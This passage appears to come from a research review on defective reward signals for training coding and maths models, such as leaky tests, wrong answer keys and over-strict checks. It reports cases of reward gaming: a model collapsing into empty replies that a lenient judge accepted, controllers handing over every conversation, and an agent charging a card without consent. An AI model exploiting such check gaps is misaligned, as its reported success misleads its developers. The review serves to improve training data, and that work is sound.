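Ordinary weak tests have done less harm so far. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models for 400 steps, with either about three tests per problem or about a hundred. In the main experiment, the weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, and almost half of the false passes they rewarded were programs with real bugs. Yet on new problems, scored with the stronger tests, the two groups of models finished only 0.2 points apart. The share of false passes did not grow during training, which suggests that the models kept making their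 existing mistakes instead of learning to exploit the tests. This is probably because each gap in the tests accepted a particular wrong program for one problem, so no single habit was rewarded across all problems. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still find such a habit.

Wrong answer keys are more harmful. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a set of supposedly wrong mathematics answers that earlier researchers had used to show that models can learn from bad data, and found that about 16 percent were right. With those removed, models trained on wrong answers scored 8 to 10 percent lower than models trained on correct ones, and five newer training methods did not make up the difference. Zhu and Kang also corrected 372 of 600 database questions from BIRD by hand. Models trained on the original versions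 were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Tests that reject correct work have a similar effect on coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* compared models trained on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks with models trained on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) also reports that training on unfiltered command-line tasks with faulty checks produced a weaker agent, but the two sets of tasks it compared may have differed in other ways.

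### Which defects to fix first

Before training, developers should remove any false pass that an agent can earn on many tasks with one simple habit, such as credit for an empty reply, a stock phrase or an unchanged database. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model judge sometimes accepted empty answers. In five of ten training runs on mathematics problems, the model being trained collapsed, mostly into writing nothing. The controllers in *Agents' Last Doubt* that handed over every conversation are a similar case. Developers can find most of these faults with little effort by running an idle agent and an agent that always gives the same reply.

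The next faults to fix are wrong answer keys and narrow tests, starting with tasks that the model sometimes solves. Many developers drop the tasks that a model never solves, and in SWE-Gym 74 percent of those had a test that rejects correct fixes. But when every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the task, right or wrong. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts it learned from. In one, the request was to add a warning to a program, but the hidden test required the original developer's exact wording, so training rewarded the attempts that happened to reproduce it, while other correct fixes failed. Dropping the unsolved tasks left these faults in place and brought no overall improvement on the two benchmarks.

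Fixing false passes that are specific to one task is usually not urgent, though the evidence comes from small models. In the SWE-Gym experiment, about a quarter of the passing patches were wrong. Adding tests that caught a quarter of those made no detectable difference to the trained model's benchmark scores, but the benchmarks' own tests may accept the same kinds of mistake. A check that takes little compute can show which problems to fix first. Before training, Zhang collected 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. The count was a good guide to which problems would later reward wrong programs.

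Corrupt successes may need attention later in training. *FAPO* (2025) studied correct mathematics answers reached through faulty reasoning. Rewarding them helped the model improve quickly at first, but later held it back by reinforcing unreliable reasoning. But a customer service agent that charges a card without asking has done harm even if the amount is right, so a developer training such an agent has good reason to check for consent from the beginning.

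The training reward can't show whether any of these repairs worked. Stricter tests lowered it by about 13 points on the affected SWE-Gym tasks, but almost all of that drop came from patches that passed the old tests and failed the new ones, not from a change in the model. To find out whether the model has improved, developers need separate tasks with a scoring rule they have checked independently.
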